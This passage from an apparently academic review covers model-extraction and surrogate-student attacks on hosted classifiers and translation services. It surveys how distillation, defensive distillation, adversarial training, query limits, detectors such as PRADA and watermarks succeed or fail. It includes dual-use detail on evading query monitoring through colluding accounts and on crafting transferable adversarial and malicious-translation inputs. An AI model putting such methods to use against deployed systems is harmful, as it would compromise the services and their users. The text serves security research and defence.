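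The last row explains most of the gap on MNIST. Moshruba and Parsa sent each query five times and trained the student on the most frequent answer. The rate for chosen answers rose about sixfold, to the level for the ordinary network, but fidelity on real digits stayed the same, so an attacker who measured only fidelity would have missed the improvement. The spiking network already gave its most common answer 99.7% of the time on real digits, so repeating those queries changed little. On random inputs it did so only 63.6% of the time. The artificial queries, from which the student learns where the boundary runs, probably lay in between.

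This is also good evidence that the target's answers affect transfer, since the target, the student's architecture and the query method stayed the same. But the study compares reliable answers with noisy ones. It does not include a surrogate trained on correct labels, which might have done just as well as the student trained on majority answers.

### Errors that the answers reveal

If fidelity is a poor guide, a more direct approach is to plant a known error in a model and see whether its students learn it. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, did this with Nano-GPT, a small language model that predicts text one character at a time. They changed every "the" to "tha" in a collection of Shakespeare's writing and trained a teacher on the result. The students learned from both the original text and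 the teacher's probabilities, while a control model learned from the original text alone.

The researchers then counted how often each model completed "th" as "tha" or "the". The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the training loss that comes from the teacher, and the rest comes from the correct text.

| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the planted error | 454 | 285 |
| Control without a teacher | 105.9 | 665.1 |
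| Student, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 106.0 | 675.5 |
| Student, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 199.1 | 583.4 |
| Student, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 436.2 | 343.6 |

The student counts are averages over ten runs. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the student did not pick up the error. At 0.5 its count was about 27% of the way from the control's to the teacher's, and at 0.9 about 95%. The control presumably produced its 106 completions because "tha" begins common words such as "that" and "than", although Mason-Williams and colleagues write that "tha" never occurs naturally in the text.

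The mathematics of the loss explains the steep rise. At a temperature of 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit for class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = (1-\alpha)(q_k - y_k) + \alpha(q_k - p_k)$$

where $q$ holds the student's probabilities, $p$ the teacher's, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient is zero when

$$q_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \alpha\,p_k$$

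So the student is trained toward a weighted average of the correct answer and the teacher's. If the correct next letter is "e" and the teacher gives "a" a probability of 1, the student should give "a" a probability of $\alpha$. If the student outputs its most likely letter, it will switch from "e" to "a" when $\alpha$ passes 0.5.

The student in a black-box attack has no correct labels, which amounts to $\alpha = 1$. It should therefore copy this kind of error very well, even from hard labels, if the queries reveal it. The queries here revealed it constantly because "th" is very common in English text. An adversarial weakness is much harder to observe because it may affect only images altered in one particular way. A student that never queries the target near those images has no direct evidence of the weakness.

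The rest of the study confirms that what a student inherits depends heavily on how much information the teacher's answers contain. In one experiment, the teacher and students were ResNet-50s trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, so its answers on those images added almost nothing to the correct labels. The students disagreed with it on 15.1% of test images, barely below the 15.3% for independent models that shared its architecture and starting weights. The researchers then trained another teacher on randomly distorted images, which lowered its training accuracy to 84% but made it slightly more accurate on new images. Its students disagreed with it on 13.6% of test images, compared with 19.6% for the independent models. The students' rate of agreement with the teacher's wrong answers was about 12 percentage points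 higher than the best control's.

This fits the results of Oliynyk and colleagues, whose student models copied few of the targets' mistakes when the queries were what appear to be the targets' own training images. An attacker who wants to copy a target's peculiarities would do better to query it with inputs it is likely to get wrong.

Mason-Williams and colleagues found the same imbalance wherever students clearly learned from their teachers. Agreement rose more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its correct ones. For Nano-GPT trained on the unaltered text, the largest increases were about 10 points on wrong answers and just over 2 on correct ones. Part of this gap must arise because independent models already agree on most of the inputs that the teacher gets right, so agreement there can't rise much further. The imbalance still helps an attacker, because the added agreement is mostly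 on the teacher's errors.

A student's accuracy does not show what it inherited from its teacher. In several experiments, the most accurate models came from a control that replaced the teacher's probabilities with the same value for every class. These uniform probabilities contain no information about the task and only discourage overconfidence. A student can therefore improve through distillation without learning anything specific to its teacher.

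### Traits that the answers don't reveal

Research on subliminal learning suggests that a student can also inherit traits unrelated to its training data. In a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues, a language model with a trait such as a strong preference for cats generated sequences of numbers. A second model, trained further on only those numbers, developed a preference for cats too. If adversarial weaknesses could be passed on in the same way, an attacker's queries would not need to be related to those weaknesses for the student to inherit them.

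Cloud and colleagues observed this transfer only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers can then push the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights had moved, which changes the student's behaviour on other subjects. An attacker who guesses the architecture and trains from random weights will not have this shared starting point.

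Even with a shared base model, the effect may be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a popular shortcut for further training that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The number of added weights depends on a setting called the rank. Transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the context. For example, students trained with a standard instruction at the start of each conversation did not show the trait in their writing without that instruction.

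*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (October 2026) treats the transmission as real but finds it not very precise. In one test, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public language model, a preference for one of 30 colours, then measured which colours its students came to favour. The preferences spread within clusters of related traits. Early in training, a student moved towards several similar traits at once, and the differences between them emerged later. So some of what a student appears to inherit from its teacher could equally have come from a teacher with a similar trait.

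None of these experiments measured adversarial examples, and a preference for a colour is very different from an image classifier's vulnerability to them. A shared starting point might still matter for images, because many classifiers start from the same public ImageNet weights. The pretrained students of Oliynyk and colleagues reproduced about half the mistakes of a pretrained ResNet-34, but only about a fifth of those of a ResNet-34 trained from scratch. Shared starting weights would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in how hard the misclassified images were. The pretrained target made fewer than half as many mistakes as the other target, and its mistakes may have been on images that nearly every model gets wrong.

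### Distillation from models other than the target

Distillation might improve a surrogate even if its teachers have no connection to the target. In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) trained small ResNet-18 students on the probabilities of two larger CIFAR-10 classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161. They then attacked a third network, GoogLeNet, which was not used in the training. One type of student switched teachers every four passes through the data, and the other learned from both at once. The attacks typically changed an image by about 25 of the 255 brightness steps.

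| Surrogate | Success with one sign step | Success with many steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (teacher) | 78% | 93% |
| DenseNet-161 (teacher) | 76% | 91% |
| Both teachers, outputs averaged | 77% | 96% |
| Student, alternating teachers | 86% | 95% |
| Student, both teachers at once | 83% | 93% |
| GoogLeNet itself (full access) | 88% | 100% |

In single-step attacks, the students outperformed their own teachers and nearly matched an attacker with full access. In attacks with many steps, the better student came within a point of the averaged teachers and produced its examples six times faster.

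It isn't clear that distillation is why the distilled ResNet-18 beat the larger networks, because the researchers did not attack GoogLeNet through a ResNet-18 trained without teachers. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks made on simpler surrogates transfer better on average, so a plain ResNet-18 might have beaten the larger networks too. All of these surrogates are independent of the target by the test at the start of this section. At most, the students inherited weaknesses common to a ResNet and a DenseNet, which GoogLeNet may well share.

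Pradhan and colleagues also found that attacks transferred better with a distillation temperature of 1 than with 5 in every comparison. For the student with alternating teachers in the table, the success rate of the many-step attack was 95% at a temperature of 1 and 85% at 5. They suggest that very soft probabilities may hide the decision boundaries from the student.

Mason-Williams and colleagues found something similar with a small language model as the student. Its largest gain in agreement with the teacher's mistakes fell from 6.32 points at a temperature of 1 to 3.80 at 2 and 2.20 at 4. Their result is harder to interpret because their formula omits the factor $T^2$ that normally keeps the teacher's influence constant as the temperature changes, though a later passage mentions it. Without that factor, a higher temperature gives the teacher less weight. The lower weight can't explain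 everything that Pradhan's group saw, since the teacher's term was the only one in the loss for half of their students. High temperatures helped Hinton's students become accurate, but they may be the wrong choice for a student meant to support an attack.

The other reported finding, that adding hard labels helps, is much weaker. These labels were the correct ones from the dataset, which a black-box attacker may not have. At a temperature of 1, they raised the one-step success rate from 82% to 86% for the student with alternating teachers, but lowered it from 84% to 83% for the student with both teachers at once. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a lower learning rate, the hard labels did not help at that temperature.

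### Whether robustness passes to the student

An attacker facing an adversarially trained target wants the student to inherit the target's robustness too, because adversarial examples made on robust surrogates transfer better to robust targets. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), Goldblum and colleagues examined whether students inherit robustness from a defender's point of view. Adversarial training is slow because it requires new adversarial examples for every batch of training images. If robustness survived distillation, a company could train one robust teacher and distill many small models from it.

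"Adversarially Robust Distillation" found that a student can inherit some of its teacher's robustness. A student distilled from a robust teacher was harder to fool than a network trained in the ordinary way. The paper's own method, also called adversarially robust distillation, did better still. It trains the student on adversarially altered inputs to give the teacher's answers even under attack. The resulting student closely imitated the teacher's decision boundary.

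So a student trained on a robust target's probabilities may be more robust than an ordinary surrogate, and therefore more useful against that target, even if the attacker takes no special steps. These results come from soft labels, though, and hard labels contain much less of the information that distinguishes a robust model from an ordinary one of similar accuracy.

Later work showed that a more robust teacher does not reliably produce a more robust student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) reports that, among students trained from a range of public robust models, the teacher's robustness correlated negatively with the student's. It traces the problem to training images that a small network cannot learn to classify robustly. To identify these images, the researchers trained 60 robust models of each architecture and looked for images that all 60 got wrong.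 They found 5,217 such images for ResNet-18 among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but only 1,559 for a much larger network. A large teacher can therefore be confident about images that its student has no reliable features to classify.

Their analysis uses a classifier with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, whose output $f$ is positive for one class and negative for the other. With $\ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$ and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the student's loss on an image is

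$$L = \sigma\big(y f_T(x)\big)\,\ell\big(y f_S(\tilde{x})\big) + \sigma\big({-y} f_T(x)\big)\,\ell\big({-y} f_S(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\tilde{x}$ its adversarial version, $f_T$ the teacher and $f_S$ the student. If the teacher is confident and right, the first weight is close to 1 and the second close to 0. The loss then keeps pushing the student towards the correct answer. A student that lacks the necessary features can only reduce the loss by memorising noise in that image, and an attacker can exploit the memorised pattern on other images. If the teacher is undecided, $f_T(x) = 0$ and both weights are one half. The loss is then lowest when the student is undecided as well, so it does not push the student to memorise noise. For a simplified network that cannot represent one of two useful features, Lee and Chung prove that this difference decides whether the student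 is robust on new data.

The experiments fit the theory. The researchers tested five methods of adversarial distillation, each with two teachers. Students averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, when the teacher was confident on the unlearnable images, and 50.59% when it was uncertain on them. Accuracy on unaltered images was similar (84.33% and 85.10%). The two teachers differ in many ways besides their confidence, but across a wider collection of public models, uncertainty on these images also correlated with more robust students.

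An attacker could in principle use the same loss to train a robust student. The loss uses the teacher's output only on the original image $x$, so the altered images would need no further queries. But a target that returns hard labels is equivalent to a teacher that is completely confident on every image, including those the student can't learn. The loss then reduces to ordinary adversarial training on the target's labels. Any robustness the student gained would come from the attacker's training procedure, and an independent surrogate could gain it the same way.

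## Defences and how they fail or hold

The owner of a model can make it harder to fool or harder to copy. A model that is harder to fool resists adversarial examples from any surrogate. Preventing copying removes only the advantage that a student has over an independent surrogate, which was 4 to 8 percentage points in the closest published comparison.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned knowledge distillation into a defence. They kept the architecture the same throughout, because they wanted a more robust network and not a smaller one. The owner follows four steps:

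1. Train a network on the correct labels, with the softmax at a high temperature $T$.
2. Run it on its own training images, still at $T$, and record the probabilities.
3. Train a new network of the same design on those soft labels, again at $T$.
4. Discard the original network and deploy the new one at temperature 1.

They expected soft labels to help because a hard label pushes a network to be certain even about a badly written 7 that looks like a 1. They also calculated how the temperature affects the gradients. If $z_l$ are the logits and $q_l$ the probabilities at temperature $T$, the probability of class $i$ changes with pixel $x_j$ at the rate

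$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{l \neq i} q_i\, q_l\, \frac{\partial (z_i - z_l)}{\partial x_j}$$

With the logits held fixed, a higher temperature makes the model's output probabilities less sensitive to changes in the input. Papernot and his coauthors supposed that the weights would preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, but they said the idea needed further analysis.

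The test of the defence used 100 images from each dataset. The goal was to make the network classify each image as each of the nine wrong classes. The attack had full access to the network and could change up to 112 input values by a large amount. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Temperature in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
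| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The defence lowered accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature, and sometimes raised accuracy on CIFAR-10. It also shrank some gradients by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. Dividing by a temperature of 100 in the formula accounts for a factor of only 100, so the rest of the reduction must have another cause.

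Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the distilled network's vanishing gradients to the size of its logits. In training, the softmax divides the logits by a temperature of 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. Their average total size was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the owner then sets the temperature to 1, the softmax no longer shrinks these logits, and it gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others almost exactly 0. Every term in the gradient formula multiplies the probabilities of two different classes, so the whole gradient vanishes.

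If an ordinary two-class network gives the right class a logit 4 higher than the wrong one, the wrong class has a probability of 1.8%. If distillation multiplies the gap to 400, the probability falls to about $10^{-174}$. The 32-bit numbers that most networks use can't represent anything below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores a zero and the attacker's gradient is zero too. But multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so on its own it leaves the decision boundary where it was, with the same adversarial examples just beyond it.

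### Getting around a masked gradient

Defensive distillation turned out to be weaker against attacks that use an approximation of the target model than against attacks with full access to the target. In 2015 Papernot and his coauthors already expected attackers to train such approximations when they couldn't see inside the target, but they tested only full-access attacks, which looked like the harder test for a defence.

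Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation in the paper that introduced the student attack. They used it to train MNIST targets at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, then attacked each target with the fast gradient sign method, both directly and through a student trained on its labels. The direct attack failed, but the attack through the student worked at all three temperatures. The student had not been distilled at a high temperature, so its gradients were still usable, and they pointed towards a boundary that the target roughly shared.

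They called this kind of defence gradient masking, because it makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the errors those gradients would lead to. Their simplest example is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no gradient. An attacker can still build adversarial examples on a smoothed version of the classifier and submit them to the original. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* also counts defensive distillation as gradient masking, and notes that Papernot's group later revised the method to deal with numerical instabilities.

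In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with full access to the model and no surrogate. They modified the attack that Papernot's group had used, dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax to restore the gradients to a normal size, and making two smaller changes. Against a network distilled at a temperature of 100, the modified attack produced the attacker's chosen answer 96.4% of the time and changed about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They warned that this comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack on distilled networks.

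*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, August 2016) introduced three attacks, which respectively keep small the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean length of the change, and the largest change to any pixel. All three succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. To reach a randomly chosen wrong answer, the attacker needed a change of average Euclidean length 2.2 on distilled MNIST networks and 1.76 on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 the lengths were 0.60 and 0.33. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost nothing, which is a bit harsh for CIFAR-10, where the change had to be nearly twice as large. But a length of 0.60 spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values is only about 0.011 each, or 3 of the 255 brightness steps. The distillation temperature made no difference to the length needed on MNIST (the correlation was −0.05).

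Carlini and Wagner's explanation, that the computer rounds tiny gradients to zero, is evidently incomplete. Dividing the logits by $T$ made other attacks work again, but the fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks, and they said they couldn't explain why.

They also broke the defence by transfer, using an ordinary network as the surrogate. For this they needed adversarial examples well beyond the surrogate's boundary. If $Z(x')_i$ is the surrogate's logit for class $i$ and $t$ is the answer the attacker wants, their method keeps the change small while also minimising

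$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the attacker gains nothing by changing the input further once the wrong answer's score matches the right answer's, whereas with $\kappa = 20$ they continue until the wrong answer leads by 20. That lead leaves room for differences between the surrogate's boundary and the target's. Examples built with the smallest possible change lack this margin. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* confirms that transfer rose with $\kappa$, including to distilled networks.

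This surrogate had never seen the distilled network's answers, so an attacker can defeat gradient masking without copying the target. The attacker needs a model with usable gradients, and an independent surrogate has them. Neither group compared the two kinds of surrogate on the same distilled target, so a student may still have worked better. Carlini and Wagner concluded that a defence has to stop adversarial examples that transfer from an undefended model, because otherwise attackers will build them there.

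### Adversarial training

Unlike gradient masking, adversarial training can move the decision boundary itself away from the training images. Papernot and colleagues tested it on target models trained on MNIST, using the fast gradient sign method in both training and the attacks. The table shows how often each model was wrong.

| Attack | Trained at 0.15, attacked at 0.3 | Trained at 0.15, attacked at 0.4 | Trained at 0.3, attacked at 0.3 | Trained at 0.3, attacked at 0.4 |
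|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's examples, tested on the target | 38.54% | 71.25% | 1.31% | 10.30% |
| Direct attack on the target | 10.12% | 43.29% | 0.91% | 29.56% |
| Student's examples, tested on the student | 94.91% | 99.75% | 93.55% | 99.48% |

The targets trained at 0.15 show signs of gradient masking. An attacker who could see only their labels did much better than one with full access, which shouldn't happen if the gradients reliably point toward the nearest errors. Training at 0.3 produced a target that neither attacker could fool at the same budget. At 0.4, the attacker with full access did better than the one using a student, as is usual. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against very small changes only masks gradients, while training against larger ones can stop the attack.

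The students misclassified over 93% of their own adversarial examples even when their target resisted nearly every attack, so training on the target's labels had not made them robust. In later experiments, robust surrogates did better against robust targets, so the 10.30% may understate what a well-prepared attacker could do. The table also leaves out attacks with many small steps, which are usually stronger than the single-step attacks these targets were trained against.

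The defence requires adding adversarial examples throughout training. Google's service didn't allow that in 2016, so Papernot and colleagues approximated it by adding large batches now and then. The resulting model misread 8.75% of ordinary digits. After six rounds of augmentation, it misread all of the student's adversarial examples.

Adversarial training is slow because a ten-step attack adds ten gradient computations per batch of images to the one that ordinary training needs. It also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. In the collection that Fenaux and colleagues tested, ordinary CIFAR-10 models averaged 94.02% on these images and robust ones 87.72%. On ImageNet the averages were 75.78% and 71.66%. The models differ in architecture, and not all the robust ones rely on adversarial training, so these gaps are only a rough estimate of its effect.

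The strongest of the nine attacks in each case shows most clearly what the owner gets in return. The table gives the share of images that the targets misclassified, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Targets | No attack | Best attack through ordinary surrogates | Best attack through a robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.98% | 98.43% | 95.48% |
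| CIFAR-10, robust | 12.28% | 16.89% | 29.47% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 24.22% | 71.09% | 56.15% |
| ImageNet, robust | 28.34% | 32.01% | 36.49% |

By late 2025, robust training held up well against transferred examples at these budgets. Earlier evaluations overstated its strength because they used only ordinary surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging attack made with a robust surrogate lowers a robust target's accuracy by 17.19 points, 3.73 times the drop from the most damaging attack made with an ordinary surrogate.

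An attacker does better with a surrogate of the same type as the target, so Fenaux and colleagues asked whether an owner should keep the type secret. Take one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet. Robust targets get 36.41% of images wrong if the attacker uses a robust surrogate and 30.01% if they use an ordinary one. For ordinary targets the figures are 34.84% and 58.16%. An owner who announces a robust model should therefore expect 36.41%. An owner who secretly deploys an ordinary model with probability $p$ can make the attacker's two options equally good:

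$$58.16\,p + 30.01\,(1-p) = 34.84\,p + 36.41\,(1-p)$$

This gives $p \approx 0.215$ and an error rate of 36.07%. Secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 points here, and by no more than 1.04 points for any of the nine attacks. If the attacker can also choose the attack, the reduction is 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. An attacker with a few queries could probably discover the type anyway by submitting examples from both kinds of surrogate and seeing which ones work.

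Fenaux and colleagues also mention provable defences, which guarantee that no change to the input up to a certain size can alter the model's answer. Such a guarantee would cover examples built on a student, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker found them. They consider these defences often impractical because of the computation they require.

### Returning less information

A service that hides its probabilities and returns only labels gives a student less to learn from. Tramèr and colleagues called this the most obvious countermeasure and measured how many more queries a near-perfect copy then takes. For regressions with several classes, copying from labels took 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 at most, a hundred times more than solving equations with the probabilities. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, the largest model, a digit classifier with 650 parameters,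 would have cost about 7 cents to copy with the probabilities and $6.50 without them.

Refusing queries with missing fields would have raised the number of queries needed to copy one decision tree, a 318-leaf model of tax patterns, from 29,609 to 101,057. It would also have denied predictions to honest users with incomplete records.

A milder option is to round the probabilities. BigML already rounded to five decimal places, and Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five made no difference to equation solving. Even with two or three places, equation solving still did much better than attacks that used only labels. In a logistic regression, for example, a true output of 0.881 gives log-odds of 2.00. If the service rounds the output to 0.88, the attacker calculates 1.99, which is close enough to be useful. Rounding causes large errors only near 0 and 1, where 0.9975 becomes 1.00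 and the log-odds become infinite. An attacker can avoid this problem by choosing inputs that give less extreme probabilities.

Rounding worked better for some decision trees, because the attack tells leaves apart by their scores. When scores were rounded to three or four decimal places, many leaves looked the same, and the attack failed badly on most of the classification trees. On two others, it worked as well as before until the scores were rounded to two places. Rounding confidence scores did not protect trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the predicted number itself identifies the leaf.

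The owner can also add noise to the probabilities. If the noise never changes the most likely class, an attacker can discard the probabilities and train on the labels, as Papernot's group did with Amazon's model. This defence can at most limit the attacker to hard labels, which were enough for the attacks of 2016. Noise that sometimes changes the label also gives honest users wrong answers. If the noise is fresh for each query, the attacker can repeat the query and take the most common answer, as Moshruba and Parsa did with their spiking network.

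Tramèr and colleagues considered two more options without testing them. The first, differential privacy, limits how much a model's behaviour can reveal about any one training record, but it doesn't stop someone from copying the model. For example, a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero is perfectly private, yet anyone can copy the resulting model. Applying the same idea to the model's parameters might work, but they left open how. They also suspected that models made of many parts, such as random forests, would be harder to copy exactly, though attackers might still be able to fool these models.

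### Why a poor copy is good enough

All these measures make copies worse or more expensive, which helps an owner worried about theft. A rival who wants to sell the copy needs it to be right about nearly every input that customers send. A digit reader with 67% accuracy would not sell when anyone can train one that reaches 99%. But a copy that poor can be enough for an attack. Papernot and colleagues used a student with 67% accuracy to make MetaMind's network misread 78.72% of altered digits.

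The attacker can tolerate the student's mistakes because they already know what each digit is and use the student only to decide which way to move each pixel. These directions don't have to be very accurate either if the perturbation budget is large enough, as the earlier arithmetic on gradient signs showed.

An attacker who needs only one success can also tolerate many failures. If each input has a 20% chance of fooling the target, and the attacker can try ten whose chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Real attempts against one model aren't independent, and some systems don't allow ten tries, but such an attacker can still tolerate a much higher failure rate than a paying customer can.

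Tramèr and colleagues made a similar point when they compared their work with the student attack: evading a model seems easier than extracting it, both in theory and in practice. So a defence that lowers the accuracy or fidelity of copies doesn't necessarily make the target safer from evasion. Oliynyk and colleagues treat accuracy, fidelity and transfer as separate measures of a stolen model. An owner worried about evasion should measure transfer and compare it with the transfer rate from an independent surrogate.

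### Limiting and watching queries

A limit on queries per account is much more effective against some attacks than others. The table assumes a service that allows 1,000 queries a day and charges Amazon's 2016 price.

| Attack | Queries | Days with one account | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student for Amazon's or Google's digit classifier, three rounds | 800 | 1 | $0.08 |
| The same, six rounds | 6,400 | 7 | $0.64 |
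| Near-exact copy of a small neural network from labels | 108,200 | 109 | $10.82 |
| Forcing a chosen answer on one ImageNet photograph by estimating gradients from labels | 2.7 million (median) | 2,700 | $270 |
| Student for a CIFAR-10 classifier, trained on images from a second network | 8 to 30 million | 8,000 to 30,000 | $800 to $3,000 |
| Independent surrogate | 0 | 0 | $0 |

A limit of 1,000 queries a day per account would stop attacks that need millions of queries but hardly delay the student attack of 2016. Papernot and colleagues suggested that owners could raise the number of queries an attack needs by using more complex models or inputs with more dimensions. Their traffic sign attack used 64,000 labels for two of its students, which would take 64 days to collect from one account, but an attacker with 64 accounts could collect them in a day.

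The owner can look for patterns in the queries instead of counting them. A detector called PRADA measures the distance from each new query to the closest earlier one that received the same label. These distances tend to follow a bell curve for ordinary inputs, and PRADA raises an alarm when an account's distances stop doing so. PRADA should easily catch the 2016 augmentation method, which changes every pixel by 0.1. Each new digit lies at a Euclidean distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ from the one it came from, or somewhat less after the attacker clips values outside the valid range. An account that uses this method will therefore show many nearly equal distances.

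Papernot and colleagues anticipated detection and argued that several colluding users could divide the queries among themselves. If an image and the altered version made from it arrive from different accounts, neither account's history contains the suspicious distance. An owner could compare queries across all accounts, but would then have to search a much larger record and distinguish colluding users from strangers who happen to send similar inputs. The attacker can also send real photographs instead of generating new queries from earlier ones. Real photographs lack the regular spacing of generated queries, and they train good students if the attacker can use enough of them.

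Papernot and colleagues were too optimistic when they wrote that their attack is no easier to detect than any other that uses adversarial examples. In the same paper, they give the risk of detection as a reason to limit the number of queries. Even a simple filter would flag thousands of increasingly distorted digits from one account.

Stateful detection records past queries and flags a new one if it closely resembles several of them. This works well against attacks that estimate a gradient from the target's answers, since they send thousands of slightly different versions of one image. It has far fewer queries to compare when an attacker submits an adversarial example built on a surrogate, which may need only one attempt. Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer the most realistic threat for this reason. Secrecy protects a model's parameters and query limits can stop attacks that need many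 queries, but an attacker with an independent surrogate contacts the target only to submit the finished example.

### Proving a copy afterwards

A watermark is meant to show that someone has copied a model. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it probably learned them from the original. The fingerprints described earlier serve the same purpose, but the owner doesn't have to train special answers into the model.

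A watermark must be rare enough not to trouble honest users, but a student can learn it only if the attacker's queries trigger it. Unlike the planted spelling error in the Nano-GPT experiment, a watermark made of odd answers to a handful of secret images is unlikely to show up in a few thousand queries, so a small student trained on those queries may carry no trace of it.

Even a watermark that survives copying does little against evasion, because the owner has to query the suspected copy to check for it. A thief who sells a copied model has to let customers use it, which gives the owner a chance to test it. But an attacker who wants only to fool the target can keep the student on a private computer and delete it after building the adversarial examples. Proof of copying may also have limited legal value. Oliynyk and colleagues write that current law protects models as trade secrets, so an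 owner can no longer legally protect a model once it has leaked.

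## Language models and distillation campaigns

An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel's brightness, and a translation system returns a whole sentence instead of a label. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) adapted the student attack to these conditions and tested it on the commercial translators of Google, Bing and Systran. Their results are dated, since they describe those services in April 2020, before ChatGPT. But the experiments included an independent surrogate, which the 2016 attacks on hosted classifiers lacked.

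### Imitating translation systems

The researchers sent the services about 4.5 million English sentences and trained a student network on each service's German translations. They graded the students with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. On news articles, Bing scored 32.9 and its student 32.4, and the other two students came at least as close to their targets. The researchers estimated that the data could cost as little as $10.

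They measured fidelity on their own German-to-English systems, using the target's translation as the reference. Two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds scored 62.1 against each other. A student scored 69.7 against its target, so it had learned traits of the target that training on the same data alone doesn't produce. Another student had a different architecture from its target and was trained on parliamentary debates, while the target was trained on recorded talks. It scored only 63.2, hardly more than the two independent networks.

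To build adversarial examples, the attacker uses the fact that a language network represents each word, or fragment of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the word at position $i$, and $L$ a loss that falls as the student's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. Replacing that word with one whose embedding is $e'$ changes the loss by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx (e' - e_i)^\top \nabla_{e_i} L$$

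The attacker ranks the whole vocabulary by this estimate, tries the top 50 words on the student, and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. The attacker has to try them because replacing one word with another is often too large a change for a linear estimate to be reliable.

In one attack, Wallace and his coauthors changed a few words of a sentence so that a chosen word in the translation became its opposite. In another, they garbled a malicious sentence into nonsense, which the student still translated as if it were the original. The table shows how often attacks that worked on the student also worked on the service.

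| Service | Word turned into its opposite | Nonsense with a malicious translation |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 22.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 23.0% | 11.0% |

Both attacks require a particular output, and attacks of that kind hardly ever transferred between individual ImageNet networks. In one hand-picked example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help was enough to make Google's translation give the temperature as 22°C.

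They also found universal perturbations, fixed changes that work on many inputs. One phrase made Bing leave out both the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 texts. Another made Systran's translations almost unrelated to the original ones, with a BLEU score of 5.46 between them. Seven random word fragments in the same place left scores of 62.2 and 58.8, so the damage didn't come just from adding random text.

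As a control, the researchers trained a network of the same design on the standard dataset that had supplied their English queries, using the dataset's own German translations instead of Google's. Attacks built on the control worked on Google 8.8% of the time, which Wallace and colleagues describe as about half the student's rate. They don't say which type of attack they mean, but the student's 17.5% rate for nonsense attacks fits. If that is the right comparison, training on Google's translations added 8.7 percentage points. With about 176 attacks built on each network, the student would have had roughly 31 successes and the control 15, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

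Copying may have helped this much because a sentence has many acceptable translations. A good digit classifier's labels rarely differ from a human's, but Google's German translation of a long sentence will nearly always differ from a human translator's, and the student can learn something about Google's system from each difference.

A second comparison, on the researchers' own systems, gave a larger gap. Nonsense inputs built on a student worked on its target 38% of the time. When two networks were trained on separate halves of the data, inputs built on one worked on the other 11.5% of the time. The 26.5-point gap overstates the effect of copying, because the student had also trained on the target's own source sentences, while the two independent networks shared no data. Wallace's group call the comparison "a very rough baseline".

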